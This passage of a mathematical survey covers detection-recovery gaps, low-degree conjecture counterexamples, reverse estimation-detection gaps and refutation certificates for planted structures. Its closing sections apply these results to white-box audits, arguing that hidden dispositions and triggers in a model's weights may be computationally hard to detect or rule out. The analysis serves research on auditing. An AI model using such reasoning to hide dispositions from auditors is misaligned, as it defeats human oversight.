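| $n^{0.6}$ to $n^{0.65}$ | no | by exhaustive search | yes |
| $n^{0.65}$ to $n^{0.7}$ | yes | by exhaustive search | yes |
| $n^{0.7}$ to $n^{0.8}$ | yes | by exhaustive search | no |
| above $n^{0.8}$ | yes | efficiently | does not apply |

The conjectured detection-recovery gap runs from $n^{0.65}$ to $n^{0.8}$, and the reduction covers the lower third of it, measured in exponents. It covers the same proportion at other signal strengths. The theorem does not include the case $a=b=0.3$, which lies exactly on the border. The graph family containing the ten-billion-vertex example lies in the uncovered part.

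Covering the rest would require a null distribution that resembles the planted graphs even more closely. For the submatrix problem, Schramm and Wein examined a null that matches the covariances as well as the mean. At $b=0.3$, detection is easy for $a$ below 0.4 against the original null, below 0.3 against a mean-corrected null, and below about 0.27 against their covariance-corrected null. Known efficient algorithms recover the submatrix only for $a$ below 0.2, so this null would not be enough either. Bresler and Jiang list finding a better null as an open problem.

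The variant of the planted clique conjecture assumed here includes a hint, called secret leakage. The observer knows a division of the vertices into $k$ equal parts and knows that the clique has exactly one vertex in each part. Efficient algorithms are assumed to be unable to detect cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$ even with this hint, which is a stronger assumption than the ordinary conjecture. Its main support is that low-degree polynomials and statistical query algorithms still need cliques of about $\sqrt n$ vertices when the hint is small enough.

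The reduction needs the hint because the hint gives the clique a regular layout. The pairs of vertices between any two parts form a block that contains exactly one clique edge, and the reduction processes each block separately. It converts the edges into Gaussian numbers and applies a linear map that spreads the single planted number over a patch of the block. It then adds noise to make the entries independent again, and turns each number back into an edge or a non-edge according to its sign. The reduction can lose signal when it adds this noise. Correcting the mean allows a better-behaved linear map, which preserves more of the signal.

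### Many cliques instead of one

*Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (Kothari, Vempala and colleagues, 2023) derives a detection-recovery gap from the ordinary planted clique conjecture, with no leakage. Its graphs contain many separate cliques of $k$ vertices each, which together cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of the vertices. Any two vertices not in the same clique have an edge between them with probability 1/2.

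Counting edges detects the cliques easily, as in the previous section's example of ten thousand cliques. The excess of edges is about $0.7(1-\delta)k$ standard deviations, or more than 350 if cliques of 1,000 vertices cover half the graph.

To prove that recovery is hard, Kothari and colleagues suppose that an efficient algorithm can recover all the cliques exactly, and use it to detect a single clique. They start with a smaller graph that is either random or contains one planted clique of $k$ vertices. They add new vertices that form all the other cliques, and toss a fair coin to decide whether to connect each remaining pair. They run the recovery algorithm on the enlarged graph and answer "planted" if one of the cliques it returns lies entirely among the original vertices.

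If the original graph contained a clique, the enlarged graph has the distribution that the algorithm can handle, so the algorithm finds the original clique along with the added ones. If the original graph was random, it almost certainly has no clique of $k$ vertices, so the procedure answers "null". The procedure would therefore detect a single planted clique, which contradicts the conjecture when $k$ is somewhat larger than $2\log_2 n$ but smaller than $(\delta n)^{1/2}$ by a factor of some fixed power of $n$. Even an observer who knew the location of every clique except one would still have to solve an ordinary planted clique problem to find the last one.

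The theorem covers the family of graphs that includes the ten-thousand-clique example, so the gap there follows from the planted clique conjecture alone. But the proof does not extend to a single dense subgraph with $p$ below 1, or to cliques that cover every vertex, because it needs a large random remainder in which to hide the last clique.

Kothari and colleagues describe their proof as a rare, and perhaps the only, derivation of a detection-recovery gap from the planted clique conjecture. An earlier paper by Cai, Liang and Rakhlin had claimed one for the planted submatrix problem, but Kothari and colleagues found an error in its reduction, which produces noise entries that are independent in pairs but not all together. They also call detection-recovery gaps somewhat artificial, because they depend on which null distribution is chosen as the standard. In Bresler and Jiang's work, for example,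 changing the null moves the detection threshold but leaves the recovery problem unchanged.

### Recovery would make detection too reliable

Li uses the fact that successful recovery would provide a far more reliable test than counting does. The argument starts by splitting one noisy matrix $Y$ into two. Li draws fresh noise $Z$ and forms

$$A=\frac{Y+\kappa Z}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},\qquad B=\frac{Y-\kappa^{-1}Z}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^{-2}}},$$

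for a small constant $\kappa$. Both matrices contain the planted signal, slightly weakened in $A$ and more so in $B$, but their noise is independent. A tester runs the recovery algorithm on $A$ and checks how well the resulting estimate matches $B$.

If $Y$ has no planted group, the estimate is independent of $B$, so it can match $B$ only by chance. At $a=b=0.3$, the probability of a good enough match is about $\exp(-n^{0.8})$, up to a constant in the exponent. If $Y$ has a planted group and the recovery algorithm is even moderately accurate, the match is good with at least some constant probability. The resulting test may miss many planted groups but almost never raises a false alarm. A test that uses the sum of all entries and catches half the planted groups has a much higher false-alarm rate, about $\exp(-n^{0.2})$.

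Li then argues that no efficient test has such unequal error rates, using the low-degree advantage

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\sup_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[f^2]}},$$

which measures how much larger a polynomial can be on planted data than on null data. Constant polynomials give a value of 1, so an advantage close to 1 means that polynomials of this degree are no help. In this problem the advantage must be large because detection is easy, but it is not unlimited. At $a=b=0.3$, its square $\Delta$ is at most about $\exp(n^{0.2})$ for degrees up to about $n^{0.4}$.

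Suppose a tester now receives $M$ matrices. Either all of them are pure noise, or exactly one, chosen at random, contains a planted group. The test built from the recovery algorithm could distinguish these two cases with constant probability as long as $M$ is much smaller than $\exp(n^{0.8})$, which keeps false alarms unlikely. But when $M$ is much larger than $\Delta$, the matrix with the planted group is so outnumbered that the low-degree advantage for the whole collection tends to 1. If low-degree polynomials are a reliable guide, no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing in that case. Some $M$ meets both requirements, since $\exp(n^{0.2})$ is far below $\exp(n^{0.8})$, so under the same assumption the recovery algorithm cannot exist.

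This argument excludes running times up to about $\exp(n^{0.4})$. Li improves the figure by noting that an algorithm for small matrices also works on a larger one, once the user cuts out blocks along its diagonal. With the same $\mu$ and $\rho$, a matrix of nearly $n^{1.2}$ rows lies just inside the hard range, where the argument gives its best bound. The final theorem is that when $2a+2b>1$, any algorithm whose estimate has a non-vanishing correlation with the planted group needs time at least

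$$\exp\!\big(n^{2a-o(1)}\big).$$

At $a=0.3$ this is $\exp(n^{0.6-o(1)})$, which matches the best known algorithms wherever recovery is possible. Schramm and Wein's theorem doesn't directly give a running time, and extending their approach to a new problem takes delicate calculations specific to that problem. Li's method needs only a mild bound on the advantage, and Li also applies it to community detection and to estimating unknown rotations from noisy comparisons.

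Li needs a stronger assumption, that low-degree polynomials correctly predict the difficulty of the problem with $M$ matrices even though it lacks some of the symmetry that the method usually requires. The running-time bound also assumes that if polynomials of degree $D$ fail, so does every algorithm that takes time up to about $N^{D/\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of data entries. Planted clique fits this pattern. For cliques with many more than $\log n$ but far fewer than $\sqrt n$ vertices, polynomials begin to succeed at degree around $(\log n)^2$, and the best known algorithms take time $n^{\Theta(\log n)}$.

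### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

Schramm and Wein's theorem concerns only polynomials, and Li's depends on a link between polynomials and all efficient algorithms. Hopkins proposed such a link for detection in his 2018 doctoral thesis. In the version for graphs, the null distribution is uniform, so every pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/2, and the planted distribution doesn't change when the vertices are renumbered. If polynomials of degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$, for some $c>0$, have only a bounded advantage, then no polynomial-time test should achieve strong detection once a small fixed fraction of the edges are randomly redrawn.

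The conditions exclude known exceptions. Gaussian elimination can find exact algebraic relations that low-degree polynomials miss, but a little noise destroys those relations. Without the symmetry condition, an error-correcting code is a counterexample. A random codeword looks uniform in any small set of positions, but a decoder can recognise it even after some corruption.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the version of the conjecture that links higher degrees with longer running times. In the paper's symmetric graphs, polynomials of degree up to some power of $n$ have no advantage at all, so the conjecture predicts a running time exponential in a power of $n$. Yet an algorithm detects the planted structure in only $n^{O(\log n)}$ time, despite a small amount of noise. It uses list decoding, which reconstructs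 the possible polynomials behind heavily corrupted values. Li's running-time bound relies on the same kind of link between degree and time, so it is less secure than a claim about polynomial time alone.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) extended the refutation to polynomial time. The construction gives each vertex a hidden point and evaluates fixed polynomials modulo 2 at that point to produce a list of values. A random bilinear rule applied to two vertices' lists then determines whether they share an edge. Any set of up to about $(\log n)^2$ edges is exactly as random as fair coin tosses, so polynomials up to that degree have no advantage. Other choices of the fixed polynomials raise the limit to any fixed power of $\log n$.

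A simple rank test nevertheless detects the structure in time proportional to the size of the graph. The test chooses a few anchor vertices and a separate batch of vertices. For each vertex in the batch, it records which anchors the vertex is joined to as a column of zeros and ones. It then extends each column with products of its entries and computes the rank of the resulting matrix. The columns are almost always linearly independent in a random graph, but in a planted graph the hidden polynomials confine them to a space with too few dimensions for them to be independent. If the noise rate is low enough, noise leaves enough columns unchanged for the dependence to remain.

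Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture needs a further condition, which no one has yet identified. Wein had already used "low-degree conjecture" loosely, for the belief that polynomials are a good guide for a certain class of problems, and Li concedes that this class has no precise definition. Both still consider the method useful because its predictions match the best known algorithms for planted clique, dense subgraphs and many other standard problems. The counterexamples hide algebraic codes in the data, and nobody has found a comparable code in a planted dense subgraph. This is a reasonable defence of the method for planted dense subgraphs, but it relies on a judgement about which problems are natural.

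The judgement would be harder to defend for a trained model, though none of these papers draws this inference. A model's weights come from a long computation, not from independent noise around a planted pattern, so they may contain regularities that a specialised algorithm could exploit, as the rank test does. A low-degree lower bound for an idealised audit would therefore be weak evidence that no efficient method could locate a disposition in a real model.

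Despite the counterexamples, Schramm and Wein's theorem remains true as a statement about polynomials. The proofs by Bresler and Jiang and by Kothari and colleagues do not use the low-degree conjecture, and low-degree results are only part of the support for planted clique itself.

### What low-degree failure provably rules out

Until recently, it was unclear whether a small low-degree advantage provably ruled out even tests built from low-degree polynomials. The advantage compares averages, and a polynomial with the same average on planted and null data can still differ in other ways, such as how often it takes extreme values. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues prove the first results that close part of this gap in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026).

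Hsieh and colleagues' strongest result concerns lists of $n$ random bits whose distribution does not depend on the order of the bits. If polynomials of degree around $\log n$ have a vanishing advantage, then after a little noise is added, no test can distinguish the planted list from the null one, even with unlimited time. The proof relies on the symmetry, which leaves the number of ones as the only useful information. They believe that the corresponding statement for matrices is false.

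For symmetric matrices with Gaussian entries, Hsieh and colleagues prove a narrower result about signed subgraph counts, the family of statistics that includes the signed triangle count. If the advantage is small enough up to degree $\log n\cdot\log\log n$, the count of any one fixed, connected pattern has almost the same distribution on noisy planted matrices as on null ones, so no threshold or other rule applied to that count can reliably tell them apart. Ruling out spectral methods would require the same result for patterns that grow to a size of about $\log n$, which they have not yet proved. Their theorems cover only detection, so they do not show that recovery is hard where detection is easy.

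## Estimating structure whose presence cannot be tested

In the problems discussed so far, finding a structure is at least as hard as detecting it, because an algorithm that finds the structure can also be used to test for it. Two papers from 2026 describe problems in which an efficient algorithm estimates the hidden signal accurately, although there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can detect it.

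Estimation is less demanding than recovery. An estimator must produce an object close to the hidden signal under a stated measure of distance, but it does not have to identify which vertices, rows or directions the signal involves.

### From an estimate to a test

Suppose the hidden signal $\mu$ is zero under the null distribution and has size $\|\mu\|\ge s$ when something is planted. Suppose also that an estimator's output $\hat\mu$ is almost always within distance $r$ of $\mu$ in both cases. Then

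$$\text{null: }\|\hat\mu\|\le r,\qquad\qquad \text{planted: }\|\hat\mu\|\ge s-r.$$

If $s$ is more than $2r$, a tester can compute $\|\hat\mu\|$ and answer "planted" when it exceeds $s/2$. Li's argument in the previous section has the same form, except that the tester measures how well the estimate matches a second noisy copy of the data.

*Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (Mao and Wein, 2021) gives an example where every step of this argument works. A tester sees an $n$-dimensional subspace of an $N$-dimensional space, which is either completely random or contains a planted vector $v$ with only a fraction $\rho$ of its entries nonzero. The tester runs an estimation algorithm, adds up the absolute values of the entries in the vector it returns, and divides the sum by the vector's Euclidean length. When $N$ is a million, this ratio is about 800 for a vector with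 Gaussian entries and about 80 for a planted vector with 1% nonzero entries. If nothing is planted, the algorithm still returns some vector from the subspace. But as long as $n$ is a small enough fraction of $N$, every vector in a random subspace has a ratio close to 800, so the test does not raise a false alarm.

Researchers often use the argument in reverse, treating evidence that detection is hard as evidence that estimation is hard. Mao and Wein show that low-degree polynomials fail to detect the planted vector when $n\rho$ is much larger than $\sqrt N$. They do not analyse estimation directly, but conjecture from this result that no efficient algorithm can estimate the vector in that regime.

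Later work showed that when the nonzero entries of $v$ all have the same magnitude, algorithms based on lattice basis reduction recover $v$ exactly, even where low-degree polynomials cannot detect it. They succeed because the data contain almost no noise, which is a known exception to low-degree predictions. The same algorithms also detect $v$, because the ratio of the recovered vector is easy to compute, so recovery could be easier than detection only if the recovered vector were hard to check.

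Estimation can be easier than detection only if the argument fails at the computation of $\|\hat\mu\|$, since no other step can fail. The length of a vector is easy to compute, and so is the ordinary spectral norm of a matrix, which for a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. With unlimited time, a tester can always compute the norm, so a sufficiently accurate estimate always leads to a test. But an efficient test requires an efficient way to compute or approximate the norm, and some norms seem to have none.

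### Cumulant tensors

Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference*, study one such norm. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures asymmetry. The fourth, called excess kurtosis when the variance is 1, compares the weight of the tails with that of a Gaussian's tails. All cumulants from the third onwards are zero for a Gaussian, so a nonzero one reveals non-Gaussian structure.

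For a random vector $X$ with $p$ coordinates, the cumulants of order $d$ form a tensor, an array of numbers with $d$ indices and $p^d$ entries:

$$\mathcal K_d=\nabla^d\log \mathbb E\,e^{t^\top X}\Big|_{t=0}.$$

For $d=2$ this is the covariance matrix. The tensor also determines the cumulants of the data along every direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, the $d$-th cumulant of the projection $u^\top X$ is $\langle\mathcal K_d,u^{\otimes d}\rangle$, the sum of the tensor's entries after multiplying each one by the corresponding $d$ coordinates of $u$. The tensor's spectral norm is the largest absolute value over all directions:

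$$\|\mathcal K_d\|=\max_{\|u\|=1}\big|\langle\mathcal K_d,u^{\otimes d}\rangle\big|.$$

A large norm means the data look clearly non-Gaussian along at least one direction. Analysts search for such directions in projection pursuit, a method for exploring high-dimensional data, and in independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals.

The detection problem is to decide from $n$ independent observations whether $\mathcal K_d$ is zero or has a norm of at least $s$. The estimation problem is to produce a tensor close to $\mathcal K_d$ in the same norm. A simple estimator, the sample cumulant tensor, replaces each expected value in the formula for $\mathcal K_d$ with an average over the observations. If the data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and $n$ is between $p^{d/2}$ and $p^{d-1}$, its error is at most of order

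$$\frac{p^{d/2}}{n}.$$

A rough calculation explains this figure. Each observation has length about $\sqrt p$, so it adds about $p^{d/2}/n$ to the average of the $d$-th powers along its own direction.

However, efficient detection appears to need a signal of about $\sqrt{p^{d/2}/n}$, the square root of the estimation error, which is larger than the error itself whenever the error is below 1. For $d=4$, $p=1{,}000$ and $n=10^8$, the estimation error is about 0.01 and the detection limit is about 0.1. These figures ignore constants and very large logarithmic factors.

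Suppose the true cumulant tensor has norm 0.03 when a signal is present. An estimator that always returns zero is then off by 0.03, whereas the sample cumulant tensor is off by only 0.01. The sample tensor's norm is at least 0.02 if there is a signal and at most 0.01 if there isn't, so anyone who could compute that norm could tell whether the signal is present.

The square root comes from the best efficient test that Tang and colleagues analyse. The test uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. This norm can't detect a signal when applied directly to the sample tensor, which has $10^{12}$ entries, each with an error of about 0.0001. The errors are small in any one direction, but together they make the Frobenius norm about 100 whether or not there is a signal.

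The test removes most of this noise by using only products of different observations. The result estimates the square of the Frobenius norm, with random variation of about $p^{d/2}/n$, or 0.01 in the example. A signal of 0.03 contributes at least 0.0009, which is too little to notice. The signal has to reach about 0.1 before its square is comparable with the noise. The tester must also know the lower-order cumulants.

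### How strong the evidence for the gap is

To show that no efficient test does better, Tang and colleagues construct data that are Gaussian except along one random direction, which is the same for every observation. After whitening, which rescales the data to have variance 1 in every direction, all cumulants below order $d$ are exactly those of a Gaussian. A test therefore has to use information of order $d$ or higher. They prove that low-degree polynomials have only a bounded advantage at distinguishing these data from Gaussian data when the signal is

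$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{d/2}}{n(\log n)^{8d}}}$$

up to a constant. The reverse gap follows if this failure means that every efficient test fails. Because general versions of the low-degree conjecture have counterexamples, Tang and colleagues assume it only for this particular family of distributions. They support the assumption with lower bounds for other restricted classes of algorithm on closely related problems.

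The logarithmic factor is large at practical sizes. For $d=4$ and $n=10^8$, it lowers the largest signal the theorem covers by a factor of about $10^{20}$, to about $10^{-21}$, which is far smaller than the estimator's error of 0.01. Even with the most favourable number of observations, and ignoring constants, $p$ would have to exceed about $10^{89}$ before the theorem showed a gap for $d=4$. The result is about growth rates. The gap would lie between 0.01 and 0.1 if the logarithms come from the method of proof rather than the problem itself.

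Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the spectral norm, because computing it, or even approximating it closely, is NP-hard for tensors of order three or more. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so the norms of sample tensors computed from random data could still be easier to compute. The detection problem provides evidence that these norms are hard to compute too, because if they were easy, the threshold test would detect signals that low-degree polynomials cannot.

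The gap disappears when computing time is unlimited. An estimator that checks exponentially many directions has an error of about $\sqrt{p/n}$, or 0.003 in the example, and a test can detect signals of the same order. For signals of a fixed size, efficient methods for both tasks start to work when $n$ passes about $p^{d/2}$, and Tang and colleagues conjecture that with fewer observations no efficient estimator is consistent. The reverse gap is therefore a difference between the weakest signals that efficient methods can estimate and detect once there are enough observations for both tasks.

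A short calculation with the sample tensor still gives the kurtosis along any proposed direction $u$ to within about 0.01. The difficulty is deciding whether any of the infinitely many directions has a kurtosis of 0.02 or more.

An algorithm that found the planted direction would remove this difficulty. A tester could run it on half of the observations and compute the kurtosis of the other half along the direction it returned. With 50 million observations, chance would change the result by only about 0.001, so a value near 0.03 would be obvious. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about related problems in which the tensor is known to come from a single direction, where the usual argument that estimation implies detection works. The argument does not apply to the sample tensor because that tensor does not single out any direction.

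### When the estimate is the data

The second paper, *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026), finds a reverse gap in planted clique itself. The graph has $p$ vertices. The estimate is the centred adjacency matrix, which has an entry of $+1/2$ for each pair of vertices joined by an edge, $-1/2$ for every other pair, and zeros on the diagonal. If the graph has no planted clique, every entry has mean zero. If it has one, the entries for pairs inside the clique have mean $1/2$ instead. The signal $\mu$ is the matrix of these means.

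The paper measures distance in the $k$-sparse spectral norm, which is the largest ordinary spectral norm of any block of the matrix formed by at most $k$ vertices:

$$\|M\|_{\mathrm{sp},k}=\max_{|T|\le k}\|M_{T,T}\|.$$

In this norm, a clique of $k$ vertices gives a signal of exactly $(k-1)/2$. The distance between the centred adjacency matrix and $\mu$ is, with high probability, at most a constant times

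$$\sqrt{k\log(ep/k)},$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The noise in a single block of $k$ vertices has a norm of order $\sqrt k$. The logarithm accounts for the roughly $(ep/k)^k$ blocks among which the norm picks the largest.

For a clique of 10,000 vertices in a graph of ten billion vertices, the signal is about 5,000 and the error is about 385, taking the constant as 1, so the matrix estimates the signal accurately. But the clique has only $p^{0.4}$ vertices, and if the planted clique conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can detect a clique that small. The reverse gap depends only on this conjecture, in a form that also covers randomised algorithms and testers who know $k$. It is therefore more secure than the result for cumulants, which needs its own low-degree conjecture.

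It is also much less useful than it sounds. The "estimate" is the graph with 1/2 subtracted from each entry off the diagonal, which takes no analysis of the data and does not identify any member of the clique. Recovering the members remains as hard as detecting the clique, since a list of members is easy to check. The result is a gap between detection and estimation in one particular norm.

The error is small because the $k$-sparse norm considers only $k$ vertices at a time. In the ordinary spectral norm, the same matrix has an error of about $\sqrt p$, or 100,000, far larger than the signal of 5,000. But computing the $k$-sparse norm means searching all sets of $k$ vertices for one with unusually many edges, which is essentially the original problem.

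Tang and colleagues use this observation to prove that norms are hard to approximate. Suppose detection is hard for signals of size $s$, but an efficient estimator has error $r$. Suppose also that an efficient algorithm never understates a norm and overstates it by a factor smaller than $s/(4r)$. Applied to the estimate, the algorithm returns less than $s/4$ if nothing is planted and more than $3s/4$ if something is. That would make detection easy, contradicting the first assumption, so no such algorithm exists.

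For the $k$-sparse spectral norm, this rules out approximation factors much smaller than $\sqrt{k/\log(ep/k)}$. A simple algorithm achieves $\sqrt k$, so the bound is nearly the best possible. The norm matters in practice because sparse principal component analysis maximises it to find a few variables that explain most of the variation in a data set.

In another of the paper's examples, the gap disappears when the norm is easier to approximate. The data are a tensor of order $d$, formed by adding Gaussian noise to a planted product of $d$ random vectors. The paper measures distance in the cut norm, which is based on the largest absolute sum of the entries in any block, and again uses the observed tensor as the estimate of the planted one. The error is then the noise, which has size about $\sqrt p$ in this norm, while efficient detection appears to require a signal of about $p^{d/4}$. For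 $d=3$ this leaves a gap between $p^{0.5}$ and $p^{0.75}$, conditional on a low-degree conjecture for this model. For $d=2$ both are $p^{0.5}$, so there is no gap. This agrees with an earlier result that an efficient algorithm can approximate the cut norm of a matrix to within a constant factor.

### Learning a function and testing its class

A closely related issue had come up in learning theory decades earlier. Learning, which corresponds to estimation, starts from examples of an unknown function $f$, each consisting of an input and the function's value there. The learning algorithm assumes that $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal F$ and must output a hypothesis $h$ that agrees with $f$ on almost all inputs. Property testing, which corresponds to detection, does not assume that $f$ belongs to $\mathcal F$. A tester must accept $f$ if it belongs to $\mathcal F$, and reject $f$ if it differs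 from every member of $\mathcal F$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998) showed in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* that a learner for $\mathcal F$ can be turned into a tester if it is proper, meaning that its hypothesis $h$ always belongs to $\mathcal F$. The tester runs the learner, compares $h$ with $f$ on fresh examples, and accepts if they mostly agree. If $f$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, the learner succeeds, so $h$ mostly agrees with $f$ and the tester accepts. If $f$ is far from every member of $\mathcal F$, it is far from $h$, which is a member, so the tester rejects.

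The argument fails for a nonproper learner, whose hypothesis may come from a class larger than $\mathcal F$. If $f$ agrees with a hypothesis outside $\mathcal F$, the tester still has to find out whether that hypothesis is close to any member of $\mathcal F$. This may be infeasible, as may computing the norm of an estimate. Goldreich and colleagues prove that for some classes testing is harder than nonproper learning, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

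A standard example is rules of the form "A or B or C", where each of A, B and C is a list of conditions that must all hold. Any such rule can be rewritten as a longer list of requirements, each met by satisfying at least one of three conditions, one each from A, B and C. Efficient algorithms can learn these longer lists and so predict the rule's answers. But it is NP-hard to decide whether any rule of the form "A or B or C" fits a given table of inputs and answers. Finding an accurate predictor therefore does not establish whether a rule of that form produced the data.

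Testing can also be much easier than learning. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Goldreich and colleagues give a tester that accepts every bipartite graph and usually rejects graphs that would need many changes to become bipartite. The number of vertex pairs it examines does not depend on the size of the graph. Learning a bipartite graph well enough to predict its edges requires examining far more pairs, because any pair across the two groups may or may not have an edge.

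More recent work studies learners whose guarantees depend on an assumption about the inputs, such as that they follow a Gaussian distribution. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced a framework for checking such assumptions, now called testable learning. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), a testable learner must either produce a good hypothesis or report that the assumption is false, and it must produce the hypothesis if the assumption is true.

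The assumption cannot be checked directly if closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose someone draws a huge list of points from a Gaussian, then generates data by picking from the list at random. Until points begin to repeat, the data look exactly like Gaussian data. Yet the list has probability 1 under the distribution that generated the data and probability 0 under the Gaussian, so the two distributions are as far apart as possible. A testable learner does not have to detect this difference, because it checks only the properties its guarantee depends on, such as certain averages. It may accept inputs that are not Gaussian if its hypothesis is still good.

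Testable learning replaces an unanswerable question with a weaker one that is sufficient for the purpose. The cumulant problem has no comparable remedy so far. The sample tensor's error bound depends on the tails of the data, and Tang and colleagues point out that certifying the tensor's accuracy in spectral norm may be as intractable as computing the norm.

### A model whose weights are all known

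These results suggest a limit to white-box audits. An auditor who has all of a model's weights has a perfect estimate of the model but may still be unable to evaluate the property that matters. This is an inference, since none of these papers considers trained models.

For instance, the auditor may want to know the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the model gives instructions for a crime. The weights determine this number exactly, and the auditor can compute the probability for any single prompt by running the model. But if prompts consist of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts, too many to run. The maximum over prompts resembles the maximum over directions in a tensor's spectral norm, or over sets of vertices in the $k$-sparse norm. The auditor already has all the weights, so knowing them more precisely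 would not help.

The results show only that complete access to an object does not guarantee that its properties are easy to evaluate. Computing this maximum may still be feasible for real models, because regularities in the weights or clues in the activations could make the search much easier than trying every prompt.

An auditor can instead measure something easier, such as the average rate of harmful answers over a large sample of prompts. This resembles replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm. In the cumulant example, the easier measure works only for signals about ten times stronger than the estimator's error. The average over prompts has a similar weakness, because a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a billion hardly changes it.

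The results on nonproper learning suggest that an auditor cannot show that a model lacks the disposition just by training a simpler model to imitate it, even if the imitation predicts its answers on ordinary prompts almost perfectly. The auditor would also have to show that the imitation is close to the class of models without the disposition, and that it agrees with the original on the unusual prompts where the disposition might appear.

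If an auditor's description of a disposition and its triggers includes specific inputs, the auditor can run the model on them and see whether the behaviour occurs. The reverse gaps therefore do not mean that an auditor could describe the disposition and its triggers more easily than detect it.

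## Proving that nothing is hidden

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean or the search may have been too weak. Refutation would settle which, because a refuter outputs NO on most null graphs but never on a graph that contains a dense group, whether that group was planted, arose by chance or was designed by someone.

A detector has an easier task, since it may fail on every structured graph that the planted distribution rarely produces.

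### A dense group with a normal edge count

In the earlier graph with ten billion vertices, raising the edge density within a group of ten million from 0.5 to 0.502 added about $10^{11}$ edges, or 28 standard deviations of the total number of edges.

Suppose someone now deletes $10^{11}$ edges at random from the rest of the graph, or one edge in 250 million. The total falls back to its normal value, so the edge-count test outputs "null", although the group is as dense as before. This hardly affects the test's score as a detector, because the probability that the planted distribution produces a graph with such an ordinary total is below $10^{-170}$.

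The degree variance test would still catch the change, because each member has about 20,000 more neighbours than an outsider. But a more careful editor could remove that clue as well, by taking the 20,000 edges from the pairs that join members to outsiders. Bresler and Jiang study graphs of this kind, in which every vertex has the same expected degree. With the numbers of the example, the edge probabilities are:

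| Pair | Difference from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| two members | +0.002 |
| a member and an outsider | −0.000002 |
| two outsiders | +0.000000002 |

Assuming the secret-leakage variant of the planted clique conjecture, Bresler and Jiang prove that no efficient test can tell such graphs from null graphs when $\lambda$, the signal strength that limits the known recovery algorithms, is much smaller than 1. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.16. The theorem is about graphs whose size grows, so it does not strictly apply to the example, but it suggests that adding other efficient tests would not help the observer much.

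### The gap between detection and refutation

The same theorem limits refuters. A refuter must answer MAYBE on almost all equal-degree graphs, since they contain a dense group. If it answered NO on even a small fixed fraction of null graphs, its answers would distinguish the two kinds of graph better than chance. So no efficient refuter exists when $\lambda$ is smaller than 1 by a power of $n$. (Bresler and Jiang's refutation theorem, as printed, places a condition on $k$ that should be on $n/k$. The condition here follows from their theorem on equal-degree graphs.) A refuter based on semidefinite programming, an efficient kind of optimisation over matrices, succeeds above the same threshold, up to logarithmic factors.

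If $q$ is fixed and $p-q$ shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$, counting edges detects groups larger than $n^{0.65}$, but efficient refutation can rule out only groups larger than $n^{0.8}$. With unlimited time, a refuter could rule out groups down to about $n^{0.6}$. Below that size, random graphs contain equally dense groups by chance, so no refuter can rule them out.

Efficient refutation therefore starts at the same threshold as known efficient recovery, but the evidence for hardness is more complete for refutation. Bresler and Jiang's reduction covers the whole gap between detection and refutation, but only part of the gap between detection and recovery, because they lacked a better null distribution. To show that refutation is hard, they can change the planted distribution instead, and equalising the degrees is enough.

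### Certificates that cover every graph

A refuter cannot examine every set of $k$ vertices, so it needs an argument that covers all of them at once. An eigenvalue provides one. Let $M$ be the matrix with $1-q$ for each pair joined by an edge, $-q$ for every other pair, and zeros on the diagonal. For a set of $k$ vertices, let $x$ be the vector with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. The number of edges inside the set, beyond what density $q$ would give, is

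$$\tfrac12\,x^\top M x\;\le\;\tfrac12\,k\,\Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. The inequality is true for every graph and every set, so nobody can build a graph that fools it.

For a null graph of ten billion vertices with $q=0.5$, $\Lambda$ is about 100,000. The inequality then proves that no group of ten million vertices has a density above about 0.51. The densest such group actually has a density of about 0.5009, but proving this by exhaustive search would take far too long. A refuter that relies on $\Lambda$ can therefore rule out a group with density 0.52, but for density 0.502 it has to answer MAYBE whether the graph is null, planted or thinned.

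Sum-of-squares certificates generalise this argument. Write $e(x)$ for the number of edges inside the set that $x$ describes. To prove that $e(x)$ never exceeds a bound $c$, one looks for polynomials $g_j$ that satisfy

$$c-e(x)=\sum_j g_j(x)^2+r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is zero whenever $x$ consists of zeros and ones and has exactly $k$ ones. Squares are never negative, so the identity shows that $e(x)\le c$ for every set of $k$ vertices, and anyone can check it by multiplying out. The degree of the polynomials limits how complicated the proof may be. For any fixed degree, a semidefinite program of polynomial size can search for the best bound. The eigenvalue argument is a certificate of degree 2, and higher degrees allow proofs that take account of relations among more vertices.

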